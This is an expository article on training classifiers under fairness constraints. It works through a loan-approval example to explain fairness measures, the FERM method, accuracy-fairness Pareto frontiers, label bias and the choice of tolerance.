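# Training classifiers under fairness constraints and judging the accuracy-fairness trade-off on benchmark data

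## What a fairness constraint asks of a classifier

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories by their recorded characteristics. Machine learning derives such rules from past cases with known outcomes. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Oneto and Chiappa, 2020) lists lending, hiring, pretrial detention and health care among the areas where institutions now use them. A classifier with a good overall record may still fail one group of people far more often than another. A fairness constraint limits that difference. The designer picks a rate, usually an error rate, and trains the classifier to make as few errors as possible while keeping that rate nearly equal across groups such as men and women.

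In the standard example, a bank holds records of past borrowers. Each record contains features x, such as income and credit history, and a label y, which is +1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if they defaulted. A model f computes a score f(x), and the bank approves anyone whose score is above a threshold, here zero. The prediction ŷ is +1 for approval and −1 for refusal, so "positive" means creditworthy. Many credit-risk models use the opposite coding, with default as the positive class. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, warn that this swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives and regularly confuses readers.

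### Empirical risk minimisation

A loss function ℓ puts a price on each prediction. The simplest, the 0-1 loss, charges 1 for a wrong prediction and nothing for a right one. The expected loss over the whole population of applicants is the risk:

L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The bank cannot compute this, because it does not know the population. It can compute the average loss on its own n records, the empirical risk:

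L̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk, L̂, from a set F of possible models. Vapnik (1991) gives the classic statement in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. With the 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error and the empirical risk is the frequency of errors in the training data. Minimising the empirical risk instead of the risk is safe only if the two are close for every model in F at once. When the sample is small relative to the flexibility of F, a model with no training errors may still err often on new cases.

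L̂ contains no term for groups and weights every borrower equally. A group with few records therefore has little weight in the average, and a model can perform poorly on it without raising L̂ much. Detecting this requires a sensitive attribute s, the variable that defines the groups, which in the simplest case has two values, a and b.

Deleting s from the features is not enough to prevent the problem. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to redundant encodings, which are other features from which a model can recover the group. Barocas and colleagues give the example of browsing histories. Visits to a single website may correlate only slightly with being female, but many such correlations together allow a fairly accurate guess.

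### The measures, on one table of loans

Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, 700 from group a and 300 from group b.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, approved (true positives) | 320 | 60 |
| Creditworthy, refused (false negatives) | 80 | 40 |
| Defaulted, approved (false positives) | 60 | 20 |
| Defaulted, refused (true negatives) | 240 | 180 |
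| Total | 700 | 300 |

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is (320 + 240 + 60 + 180) / 1,000 = 0.80. It is also 0.80 within each group (560 of 700 and 240 of 300), so a bank that compared only accuracies would see no difference between the groups.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of creditworthy people whom the bank approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters whom it approves. For a group g:

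TPR(g) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = g)

FPR(g) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = −1, s = g)

Group a has 400 creditworthy members and the bank approves 320 of them, a TPR of 0.80. Group b has 100 and the bank approves 60, a TPR of 0.60. The false positive rates are 60/300 = 0.20 for group a and 20/200 = 0.10 for group b. The groups therefore have different error rates despite equal accuracy. The bank rejects creditworthy members of group b twice as often as those of group a, but it also rejects a larger share of group b's defaulters, which offsets the difference in the accuracy figure.

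The common fairness measures each ask for equality in one or more such rates.

- Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates, P(ŷ = 1 | s = a) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = b), whatever the true labels. The bank approves 380 of 700 in group a and 80 of 300 in group b, or 0.54 against 0.27.
- Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates, TPR(a) = TPR(b). Hardt and colleagues explain it through loans: people who pay back should have the same chance of getting the loan in the first place.
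- Equalised odds asks for TPR(a) = TPR(b) and FPR(a) = FPR(b) together.

A classifier rarely meets any of these exactly, so one measures the shortfall. For equal opportunity the shortfall is the difference of equal opportunity, or DEO:

DEO = |TPR(a) − TPR(b)| = |0.80 − 0.60| = 0.20

Sufficiency conditions on the decision instead of the outcome. It requires people with the same prediction to have the same repayment rate in each group. Among those approved, P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = g) must be the same for both groups, and a matching condition applies to those refused. Here 320 of the 380 people approved in group a repay (0.84), compared with 60 of the 80 in group b (0.75).

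The measures can give different results for the same classifier. A classifier that made no mistakes would have a DEO of zero, but it would approve 400 of 700 in group a and 100 of 300 in group b, and so miss demographic parity by 0.24. Which measure is suitable depends on the decision the classifier is used to make.

All of these figures come from the eight counts in the table. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside because, they observe, samples estimate the underlying probabilities very accurately when groups and labels are reasonably well balanced. That is reasonable for their case study, which draws on US credit data covering some 174,000 people. It is much less reasonable for the 100 creditworthy borrowers in group b, where each decision changes the TPR by one percentage point.

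### The constrained problem

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, write the constraint in the same terms as the objective. Take the expected loss over the creditworthy members of one group only:

L⁺(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | y = 1, s = g]

With the 0-1 loss this is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the bank refuses, or 1 − TPR(g). In the example it is 0.20 for group a and 0.40 for group b, and the difference between the two is the DEO again. The learning problem becomes

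minimise L(f) over f in F, subject to |L⁺(f, a) − L⁺(f, b)| ≤ ε

The goal is to find the model with the lowest risk among those whose gap between groups is at most ε, the tolerance. With ε = 0.05 and group a's TPR still at 0.80, the bank would have to approve at least 75 of group b's 100 creditworthy applicants instead of 60. Since the population is unknown, averages over the training data again replace the expectations in both the objective and the constraint, which gives fair empirical risk minimisation (FERM). Applying the same limit to the negative labels as well gives a version of equalised odds.

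This form of constraint is general enough to be used beyond the models of 2018. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová et al., 2025) applies constraints of this kind to neural networks. For more than two groups, the constraints keep each group's average loss within a tolerance of the mean across groups.

The constraint by itself does not rule out poor classifiers. A bank that approves everyone or refuses everyone has a DEO of zero, but in the example either policy has an accuracy of only 0.50. Cutting the number of creditworthy applicants approved in group a from 320 to 240 would also bring the DEO to zero, without any extra loans to group b. Only the objective penalizes such solutions, because refusing creditworthy applicants and making bad loans both add to the risk.

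A designer can impose a fairness constraint at three points. Pre-processing changes the data so that a model trained on them learns less of the difference between groups. In-training methods, such as FERM, add the constraint, or a penalty for violating it, to the optimisation. Post-processing keeps the trained model's scores and sets a separate decision threshold for each group. Most research uses in-training methods. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveys 341 publications, of which 212 use in-training methods, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some publications counted more than once.

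### The Pareto frontier

Tightening the tolerance usually lowers accuracy, so a single figure is not enough to rank fair classifiers. Suppose the bank tests four models on the same 1,000 borrowers. Model 1 is the one in the table above. Models 2 and 3 keep its scores but lower the threshold for group b, and Model 4 raises the threshold for group a.

| Model | Approvals compared with Model 1 | TPR, a | TPR, b | DEO | Accuracy |
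|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none changed | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.800 |
| 2 | group b: 10 more creditworthy, 15 more defaulters | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.795 |
| 3 | group b: 20 more creditworthy, 45 more defaulters | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.775 |
| 4 | group a: 20 fewer creditworthy, 5 fewer defaulters | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.785 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and the fairness gap and strictly better on one of them. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) states this definition for the demographic parity gap, and it applies unchanged to the DEO. Model 2 dominates Model 4, although Model 4 would look like a sensible compromise if compared only with Models 1 and 3, because it is fairer than Model 1 and more accurate than Model 3. The models that no other available model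 dominates, here 1, 2 and 3, form the Pareto frontier. To choose among them, the bank has to decide how much accuracy it is willing to give up for a smaller gap.

Setting the tolerance is one way to make that choice. At ε = 0.20, the most accurate permitted model is Model 1. At 0.15 it is Model 2, although Model 4 is also permitted, and at 0.05 only Model 3 is. Sakata and Fukuchi use the general form of this relationship, in which maximising accuracy subject to a limit on the gap yields a point on the frontier.

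Model 4 does badly for a reason that matters whenever one group is small. Group b has only 100 creditworthy members, so ten more approvals raise its TPR by 0.10. Group a has 400, and refusing twenty of them lowers its TPR by just 0.05. The same arithmetic appears in the exact solution for a known population, which Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, set out. If group a has the higher TPR, the best classifier under an equal-opportunity constraint approves an applicant whose probability of repaying is at least

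1 / (2 − λ/π(a)) in group a, and 1 / (2 + λ/π(b)) in group b

where π(g) is the share of all applicants who are both creditworthy and in group g, and λ is the price that the optimisation puts on the gap. At λ = 0 both thresholds are one half. With π(a) = 0.4 and π(b) = 0.1, as in the example, a λ of 0.04 moves them to about 0.53 and 0.42, so the smaller group's threshold shifts roughly three times as far.

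Accuracy also tends to fall faster as the gap shrinks. Going from Model 1 to Model 2 reduces DEO by 0.10 and accuracy by half a percentage point; reducing DEO by another 0.10 lowers accuracy by two points. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) describes this pattern for the best possible classifiers, and adds that a stricter constraint can never raise the attainable accuracy, since every model that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. Results on a finite test set may not follow this pattern, and a constrained model may have higher accuracy by chance.

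An accuracy-fairness frontier depends on the set of models it is drawn from. Even the best of four trained classifiers may fall well short of the best trade-off the data allow, so Sharma and colleagues estimate the limit over all possible classifiers and want new methods compared with that limit as well as with each other.

In practice, the designer first chooses the fairness measure and the tolerance, because both enter the optimisation, then trains the model with FERM and checks the result. The check is needed because FERM replaces the exact constraint with a relaxation that is easier to solve, and a model can satisfy the relaxation while the real gap remains large. Comparing FERM with other ways to solve the constrained problem requires benchmark data such as Adult, drawn from US census records, or German Credit, a file of loan applicants. It also requires an estimate of the gap that allows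 for how few positive cases the smaller group may have in the test set, and a rule for selecting models that treats every method alike. One can then check how many of the differences in the published FERM results are larger than the noise.

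## Choosing the fairness measure and the tolerance

Fairness measures differ in how much they depend on the repayment labels. Demographic parity does not use the labels, so it suits a designer who wants equal approval rates whatever the repayment records show, or who distrusts those records. Equal opportunity assumes the positive labels are correct and does not limit how the classifier treats defaulters. Equalised odds also relies on the negative labels. The measures also reduce accuracy by different amounts, and much of that difference comes from the groups' base rates, the shares of each group with a positive label.

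### Different base rates

A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity but, as in the loan table, violates demographic parity by the difference in base rates. If half of group a's applicants and a fifth of group b's would repay, that difference is 0.30.

To reach exact parity, the bank must approve the same share r of each group. In group a, the number of approvals then differs from the number of creditworthy people by |0.50 − r| of the group, and each unit of that difference is at least one error. In group b the errors are at least |0.20 − r|. If the groups are equal in size, the overall error rate is at least

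½ |0.50 − r| + ½ |0.20 − r| ≥ ½ × 0.30 = 0.15

Any r between 0.20 and 0.50 attains this minimum. Exact parity therefore lowers accuracy by at least 15 percentage points here, even for a bank that can predict every repayment. A tolerance of ε reduces the minimum loss to (0.30 − ε)/2, or 10 points at ε = 0.10.

Accuracy is 85% at both r = 0.50 and r = 0.20, but the two values affect applicants very differently. At r = 0.50, the bank approves all creditworthy applicants and also lends to 37.5% of group b's defaulters. At r = 0.20, it refuses 60% of group a's creditworthy applicants, and the DEO rises from zero to 0.60.

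When the groups differ in size, changing decisions only in the smaller one achieves parity with the least loss of overall accuracy. That loss equals the smaller group's share of applicants times 0.30. If group b makes up a tenth of applicants, overall accuracy falls by only 3 points, but the error rate within group b rises from zero to 30%.

Unequal base rates also make equalised odds conflict with sufficiency. If an imperfect classifier has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups, 80% of the people it approves in group a repay, but only 50% in group b. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 repay in each group. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues prove in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with only one error-rate constraint, such as equal false negative rates. A bank that needs calibrated scores therefore generally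 cannot also have equalised odds.

### The best constrained classifier and its cost

No bank predicts repayment perfectly. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, worked out what a constraint costs when the features leave the label uncertain. Their preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), contains the formulas used here. They take the population's probabilities as given, so the cost they derive is a property of the problem, whatever the training method. For the demographic parity gap, the most accurate constrained classifier approves an applicant with features x when

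p(x) > ½ + μ (q(x) − w)

- p(x) is the probability that an applicant with these features repays. With no constraint, μ is zero and the bank approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay.
- q(x) is the probability that an applicant with these features belongs to group a, and w is group a's share of all applicants. The difference q(x) − w is large when the features are typical of group a.
- μ is the weight on the gap. It is positive if group a has the higher approval rate, and it grows as the tolerance shrinks. It plays the same role as the price λ in the equal-opportunity thresholds above, on a different scale.

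With w = 0.5 and μ = 0.2, an applicant whose features indicate group a with 90% probability faces a threshold of 0.58, and one whose features indicate group a with 10% probability faces 0.42. If the features include the group, q(x) is always 1 or 0 and the rule reduces to two thresholds, 0.60 for group a and 0.40 for group b. If the bank may not use the group, the rule relies on proxies for it, so a member of group b whose features resemble those of group a faces a higher threshold.

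For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies p(x) instead of shifting the threshold, and it uses the probability of belonging to group a among creditworthy people only. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* develops methods at all three stages to recover the best constrained classifier. The measure and the tolerance therefore determine which classifier is best, and the stage affects only how the designer tries to find it.

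Menon and Williamson's expression for the cost, restated in terms of accuracy, is

accuracy lost = E[ |2p(x) − 1| × 1(the constraint reverses the decision on x) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Approving someone with p(x) = 0.55 is right 55% of the time and refusing them is right 45% of the time, so reversing the decision costs 0.10. Reversing the decision on someone with p(x) = 0.95 costs 0.90. The best classifier reverses the close calls first, which explains why accuracy falls faster as the gap shrinks.

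The total accuracy lost depends on how closely the label and the group are tied. If the features carry no information about the group, q(x) equals w for everyone, approval rates are already equal, and parity doesn't reduce accuracy. If the applicants most likely to repay are also those most likely to be in group a, meeting the constraint requires reversing many clear decisions. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a single feature x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive when x is above 0, and the person is in group a when x is above some value t. At t = 0 the label and the group coincide, and exact parity lowers accuracy by 50 points, which leaves a classifier no better than refusing everyone. At t = 0.5 they overlap less, and the loss falls to about 17 points.

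Requiring equal opportunity doesn't reduce the accuracy of a perfect classifier, but it can greatly reduce the accuracy of a real one. Suppose two equal-sized groups have the base rates used above, and the bank's features sort people as follows.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger applicants | 50% of the group, each with a 0.9 chance of repaying | 20% of the group, each with a 0.6 chance |
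| Weaker applicants | 50% of the group, each with a 0.1 chance | 80% of the group, each with a 0.1 chance |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| TPR at a threshold of ½ | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The most accurate classifier approves the stronger applicants in both groups, with an accuracy of 87% and a DEO of 0.30. The bank could close the gap by approving three quarters of group b's weaker applicants, but nine in ten of them default, and accuracy would drop by 24 points. Refusing a third of group a's stronger applicants would also close the gap and would lower accuracy by only 6.7 points, so the best constrained classifier does that. It refuses people with a 90% chance of repaying and approves no additional applicants in group b. Because group a's stronger applicants are indistinguishable, it has to choose at random which ones to refuse. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and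 Cheng, 2022) includes such randomisation in its general solution for applicants who fall exactly on a threshold.

A loss of accuracy is generally unavoidable when the most accurate possible classifier has a gap larger than the tolerance. A trained classifier is usually less accurate than that, so its owner may be able to improve both its accuracy and its gap. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared existing methods with their estimate of the best attainable frontier. Many of the methods made more errors than the estimated minimum even where the fairness constraint was loose. (On Adult the minimum is uncertain, because it rests on probabilities from a logistic regression.) *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites earlier work in which researchers raised both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or by accounting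 for bias in the data they had.

### Biased labels

The theory so far assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose the records wrongly list 40% of group b's creditworthy borrowers, chosen at random, as defaulters. An applicant from group b with a true repayment probability of 0.7 then has a recorded probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The bank refuses them, because a threshold of ½ on the recorded probability is equivalent to a threshold of 0.83 on the true one. If a fairness constraint leads the bank to approve this applicant, expected accuracy falls by 0.16 on the recorded labels but rises by 0.40 on the true labels. A test set with the same bias would therefore show a trade-off between accuracy and fairness that does not exist on the true labels.

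Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that ERM with an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate classifier for the true population from data of this kind. Their assumptions are strong:

- The best classifier approves the same share of each group and errs equally often in each, at random. The two groups therefore have equal true base rates.
- Only group b's data are biased. Positive and negative cases may go missing at different rates, and some remaining positives carry a negative label, in each case independently of the features.
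- The training data are unlimited, and the classifier may treat the groups differently.

In one of their examples, two thirds of the applicants whom the best classifier would approve repay their loans. If two thirds of group b's repayers are missing from the data, group b has two repayers instead of six for every three defaulters among these applicants. Unconstrained ERM then refuses all of group b. Equal opportunity would allow this only if the classifier also refused all of group a's creditworthy applicants, which would add many errors on group a. By Blum and Stangl's condition, the constraint recovers the best classifier in this example as long as group b makes up less than three quarters of the population. More generally, if group b is at most a third of the population and the best classifier errs on fewer than a quarter of people, the constraint recovers it however many cases are missing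 or mislabelled, short of all of them.

The constraint works because this kind of bias distorts the objective but does not change the true positive rate (TPR). The positives that remain in the data are a random sample of all actual positives, so any classifier has the same TPR on both. Equalised odds also constrains the false positive rate (FPR), which changes when positives are mislabelled as negatives, so it can correct for missing cases but not for wrong labels. Demographic parity fails in an example where half of group b's positives are missing, because the best classifier no longer approves equal shares of the two groups in the data.

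In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and derive matching conditions for demographic parity. They also let the error rate vary between individuals, and extend the result to any population whose best classifier is already fair and sufficiently robust. That requirement is the main limit on the whole approach, because a constraint can recover the best classifier only if that classifier satisfies the constraint.

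The direction of the mislabelling also matters. If a tenth of group b's recorded positives are really defaulters, a classifier with a true TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in that group has a measured TPR of 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. If the two groups' true TPRs are equal, the bank would still measure a gap of 0.06, and closing that gap would make the true TPRs unequal.

Experiments under similar assumptions support the point that fairness constraints can make a classifier more accurate when the recorded labels are biased. Real datasets rarely come with a second, unbiased set of labels, so *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) simulated the bias. One experiment used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants from Florida. It treated the recorded reoffending as the truth, selected test cases so that both groups had equal base rates, and added label bias of varying strength.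 Classifiers with more equal selection rates were sometimes less accurate than an unconstrained classifier when scored on the biased labels, but they were more accurate when scored on the original labels, and their advantage grew with the bias. With the unequal base rates of the original data, fairness reduced accuracy when the label bias was small and improved it only when the bias was large.

*ABCFair* (2024) repeats the comparison on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. As fairness increased, accuracy fell on the biased labels but rose on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best conventional trade-offs did worse on the unbiased labels. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a ranking of methods on biased benchmark labels may be the reverse of the ranking a user needs.

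Label bias can be a larger problem than a shortage of data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that flipping positive labels in the disadvantaged group harmed equal opportunity considerably more than reducing the group's numbers did. Label bias can also prevent the gap from being measured correctly. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies models that outline objects in images. When the researchers increased the label corruption in a set of face photographs from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. A designer therefore needs to know something about how the labels arose before relying on either the accuracy or the DEO.

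### The case against equalising error rates

Some researchers doubt that equal error rates are a sensible aim even with good labels. Their objection follows from a proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), recounted by Zeng and colleagues, that the most accurate classifier under several group constraints uses a separate threshold for each group. In the table of stronger and weaker applicants, the bank's probabilities are correct and everyone faces the same threshold of ½. The TPRs differ because the features identify group a's good borrowers more clearly than group b's, and because the groups' chances of repaying differ. To equalise the rates, the bank must stop using the same threshold for everyone and refuse people who would very probably repay. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) raise the same conflict in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*,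 where they note that group-specific thresholds give different decisions to similar applicants.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take a milder position and treat error rates as a diagnostic. A gap in error rates between groups is a reason to investigate the features, the sample and the labels, but the designer need not remove it by moving thresholds.

Another criticism is that equal error rates can miss unfairness in the labels. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the COMPAS risk score marked 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high risk. The developer replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, the form of sufficiency that compares people classified as positive. Oneto and Chiappa argue that neither test was the right one to use. Police attention falls unevenly on neighbourhoods, so race may unfairly influence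 the label itself. A model that predicted such labels perfectly would pass both tests and reproduce the unfairness.

Defenders of equal opportunity have two replies. Hardt and colleagues regard the lost accuracy as an incentive. Without a constraint, the bank's poor information about group b harms that group's creditworthy applicants. With one, the bank bears part of the harm and can reduce it by collecting better features. The second reply is that a common threshold holds both groups to the same standard only if the predicted probabilities are right for both. In the example of the mislabelled borrowers, a threshold of ½ required a true probability of 0.83 from group b, and an equal-opportunity constraint would tend to counteract that error.

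The second reply is stronger, but it depends on evidence that the records undercount group b's successes. The incentive works only if better features exist and the bank does not find it cheaper to refuse good applicants from group a. If the labels are trustworthy, it is better to investigate the cause of a large gap before imposing a constraint. A designer who then imposes one should report each group's TPR along with the DEO, since the DEO can fall either because more good applicants are approved in one group or because fewer are approved in the other.

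### Setting epsilon

The designer first needs to know the gap of the unconstrained classifier. For demographic parity, Zeng and colleagues prove that a tolerance at or above the gap of the most accurate classifier has no effect. With a smaller tolerance, their solution moves the thresholds just far enough for the gap to equal the tolerance. The designer is therefore choosing the gap that will remain, at least in a known population.

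Sometimes an outside rule sets the tolerance. The 80% rule in US employment guidelines compares two groups' selection rates as a ratio, so it does not translate into a single limit ε on the difference between them. If the favoured group's approval rate is 0.50, the rule allows a difference of 0.10, but at an approval rate of 0.05 it allows only 0.01.

Without such a rule, the designer can train at several tolerances and compare the effects of each step. In the earlier table of four models, the first cut of 0.10 in the DEO added 10 loans to creditworthy members of group b and 15 loans to defaulters. The second cut of 0.10 also added 10 loans to creditworthy members of group b, but it added 30 to defaulters. A lender can weigh these loan counts far more easily than an ε of 0.10 against an ε of zero.

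Reducing the disparity all the way to zero requires the part of the reduction that lowers accuracy most. A tolerance of exactly zero also has other drawbacks on finite data, one of which is that the groups may have few true positive rates in common. If group a has 400 creditworthy people and group b has 99, their true positive rates can be exactly equal only at 0 or 1, because 400 and 99 have no common factor greater than 1. With a constraint of ε = 0 on the actual decisions, the bank would have to approve either all the creditworthy applicants in its training data or none of them, unless it randomised.

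Sampling error is the more general obstacle. Suppose a classifier has a true TPR of 0.80 in both groups, and the bank tests it on 400 creditworthy people from group a and 100 from group b. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) ≈ 0.045

so about one test in four would show a DEO above 0.05 although the true gap is zero. Training data contain the same kind of accident. A classifier that fits them until the gap vanishes has partly adjusted to chance, and its gap will reappear on new applicants.

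Estimates of the gap improve slowly as data are added. In the bounds that Sharma and colleagues derive, the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so an estimate accurate to 0.01 needs about 25 times as many cases as one accurate to 0.05. A bank that sets ε at 0.01 but has only 100 positive cases in the smaller group cannot confirm that it has met that limit.

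## Training under the constraint with FERM

Donini and colleagues start from a problem about the whole population, replace it with a problem on the training data, and then replace that with a version that standard software can solve. Each replacement can let the gap between groups grow.

### The definition and the two problems

FERM compares the groups by L⁺(f, g), the expected loss on group g's positive examples. A model f is ε-fair if |L⁺(f, a) − L⁺(f, b)| ≤ ε. With the 0-1 loss, this constraint limits the DEO to ε, and setting ε = 0 requires equal opportunity.

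The definition also admits other losses. The linear loss, (1 − y f(x))/2, equals (1 − f(x))/2 on a positive example and falls steadily as the score rises. With this loss and ε = 0, the condition requires

E[f(x) | y = 1, s = a] = E[f(x) | y = 1, s = b]

Creditworthy people must then have the same average score in both groups, which means their scores must be uncorrelated with group membership. FERM imposes this condition in training, although it aims for equal true positive rates.

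The population problem is to minimise the risk L(f) over the ε-fair models in F. Its solution is f\*, the model the bank would choose if it knew the whole population. The sample problem puts training averages in place of the expectations:

minimise L̂(f) over f in F, subject to |L̂⁺(f, a) − L̂⁺(f, b)| ≤ ε̂

Its solution is f̂. The training tolerance ε̂ has its own symbol because it may have to differ from the ε the bank wants to achieve.

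### What the sample problem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Donini and colleagues compares f̂ with f\*. It assumes a bound B(δ, n, F) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on n examples is within B of the expected loss for every model in F at once. Let n⁺(g) be the number of positive training examples in group g. If the bank sets

ε̂ = ε + B(δ, n⁺(a), F) + B(δ, n⁺(b), F)

then with probability at least 1 − 6δ both of the following hold:

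L(f̂) − L(f\*) ≤ 2B(δ, n, F)

|L⁺(f̂, a) − L⁺(f̂, b)| ≤ ε + 2B(δ, n⁺(a), F) + 2B(δ, n⁺(b), F)

The proof is short.

1. Apply the bound to the positive examples of each group. For every model in F, the true gap and the training gap then differ by at most B(δ, n⁺(a), F) + B(δ, n⁺(b), F).
2. The true gap of f\* is at most ε, so its training gap is at most ε̂. The best population model therefore satisfies the sample constraint.
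3. Since f̂ has the lowest training loss of all models that satisfy the sample constraint, L̂(f̂) ≤ L̂(f\*).
4. The true loss of each of these two models is within B(δ, n, F) of its training loss, so the true loss of f̂ exceeds that of f\* by at most twice that amount.
5. The training gap of f̂ is at most ε̂, and by step 1 its true gap is larger by at most the same sum again. This gives the fairness bound.

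The accuracy bound depends on all n examples, but the fairness bound depends on the positives in each group separately. For linear models with bounded weights, including those that use a kernel, B shrinks at least as fast as √(1/n). Take B = √(1/n) for illustration. With 30 positives in one group and 1,000 in the other, the slack in the fairness bound is

2 (√(1/30) + √(1/1000)) ≈ 2 (0.183 + 0.032) ≈ 0.43

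A bank that asks for a gap of zero would be guaranteed only a gap of at most 0.43. The smaller group's 30 positives account for 0.37 of this slack, so raising the larger group to 100,000 positives would only reduce the total to 0.37. Raising the smaller group from 30 positives to 120 would reduce it to 0.25. An actual bound multiplies √(1/n) by factors that depend on the flexibility of F and the required confidence, and is often looser.

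The theorem gives a worst case over all models and all populations, so the gap of a particular trained model may be much smaller. It also establishes consistency. As the number of positives grows in both groups, the true gap of f̂ falls to ε or below and its loss approaches that of f\* or better, but adding data only from the larger group is not enough.

The theorem also requires a looser tolerance in training than the bank wants, by 0.21 in the example. Donini and colleagues set the training tolerance to zero in nearly all their experiments. This strengthens the fairness guarantee, because the true gap is then at most 0.21 by step 1. But the accuracy guarantee no longer applies, because f\* will usually have some gap on the training data and so violate the stricter constraint.

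### The convex version

The sample problem is hard to solve with the 0-1 loss because the number of errors changes only when a score crosses zero. A small change in the model usually has no effect on the objective or the constraint, which leaves an algorithm that improves the model in small steps with no information about which direction to move. In a convex problem, by contrast, any solution that cannot be improved by a small step is the best overall.

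FERM makes the problem convex with two substitutions. In the objective it uses the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y f(x)}, which charges nothing for a correct prediction with a margin of at least 1 and rises in a straight line below that. The hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so a model with a low average hinge loss makes few errors. (Donini and colleagues print it with a factor of one half, which breaks this property: at a score of zero, half the hinge loss is 0.5 and the 0-1 loss is 1.)

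The hinge loss would not work in the constraint, because the difference between two convex functions is generally not convex. FERM uses the linear loss there. If m(f, g) is the average score of group g's positive training examples, the convex problem is

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ max{0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)}, subject to ½ |m(f, a) − m(f, b)| ≤ ε̂

The tolerance is now in units of the score. Doubling every weight in a linear model without an intercept doubles the difference in average scores but leaves all decisions unchanged, so an ε̂ of 0.05 no longer means a gap of five percentage points. A tolerance of zero avoids this ambiguity. Even then, groups with equal average scores can have different shares of scores above zero, so the data has to be checked to see whether the substitution closes the real gap.

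### The kernel form

Donini and colleagues apply the convex problem to the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. An SVM can transform the features into a longer list φ(x) and compute the score as an inner product, f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, with a weight vector w. A straight boundary in the transformed features can be curved in the original ones. The SVM uses only the kernel κ(x, t) = ⟨φ(x), φ(t)⟩, which measures how similar two examples are, so it never has to compute φ(x).

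Let u(g) be the average of φ(x) over the positive training examples of group g. The average score of those examples is ⟨w, u(g)⟩, so the fairness constraint depends on the data only through the difference u = u(a) − u(b). The training problem is

minimise Σᵢ ℓ(⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩, yᵢ) + λ‖w‖², subject to |⟨w, u⟩| ≤ ε

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ε absorbs the factor of one half. An intercept, if the model has one, cancels out of the constraint. At ε = 0 the weight vector must be orthogonal to u. Moving from the average creditworthy applicant of one group to that of the other then leaves the score unchanged.

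The supplement to the preprint by Donini and colleagues derives the solution for the SVM, which has the form

w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ) + ρu

The sum over examples is what an ordinary SVM produces, with a coefficient αᵢ between 0 and a fixed limit for each example. The term ρu moves the weights along u until the constraint holds. At ε = 0 one can solve for ρ directly, and the result is an ordinary SVM on features from which the component along u is missing:

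φ̃(x) = φ(x) − (⟨φ(x), u⟩ / ‖u‖²) u

The corresponding kernel is

κ̃(x, t) = κ(x, t) − τ(x) τ(t) / ‖u‖²

Here τ(x) = ⟨φ(x), u⟩ is the average similarity of x to group a's positives minus its average similarity to group b's. The denominator ‖u‖² is the average of τ over group a's positives minus its average over group b's. Every term comes from the original kernel, so any SVM program that accepts a custom kernel can train the constrained model. (When the supplement writes the kernel out in full, it leaves out one of the two factors in the numerator.)

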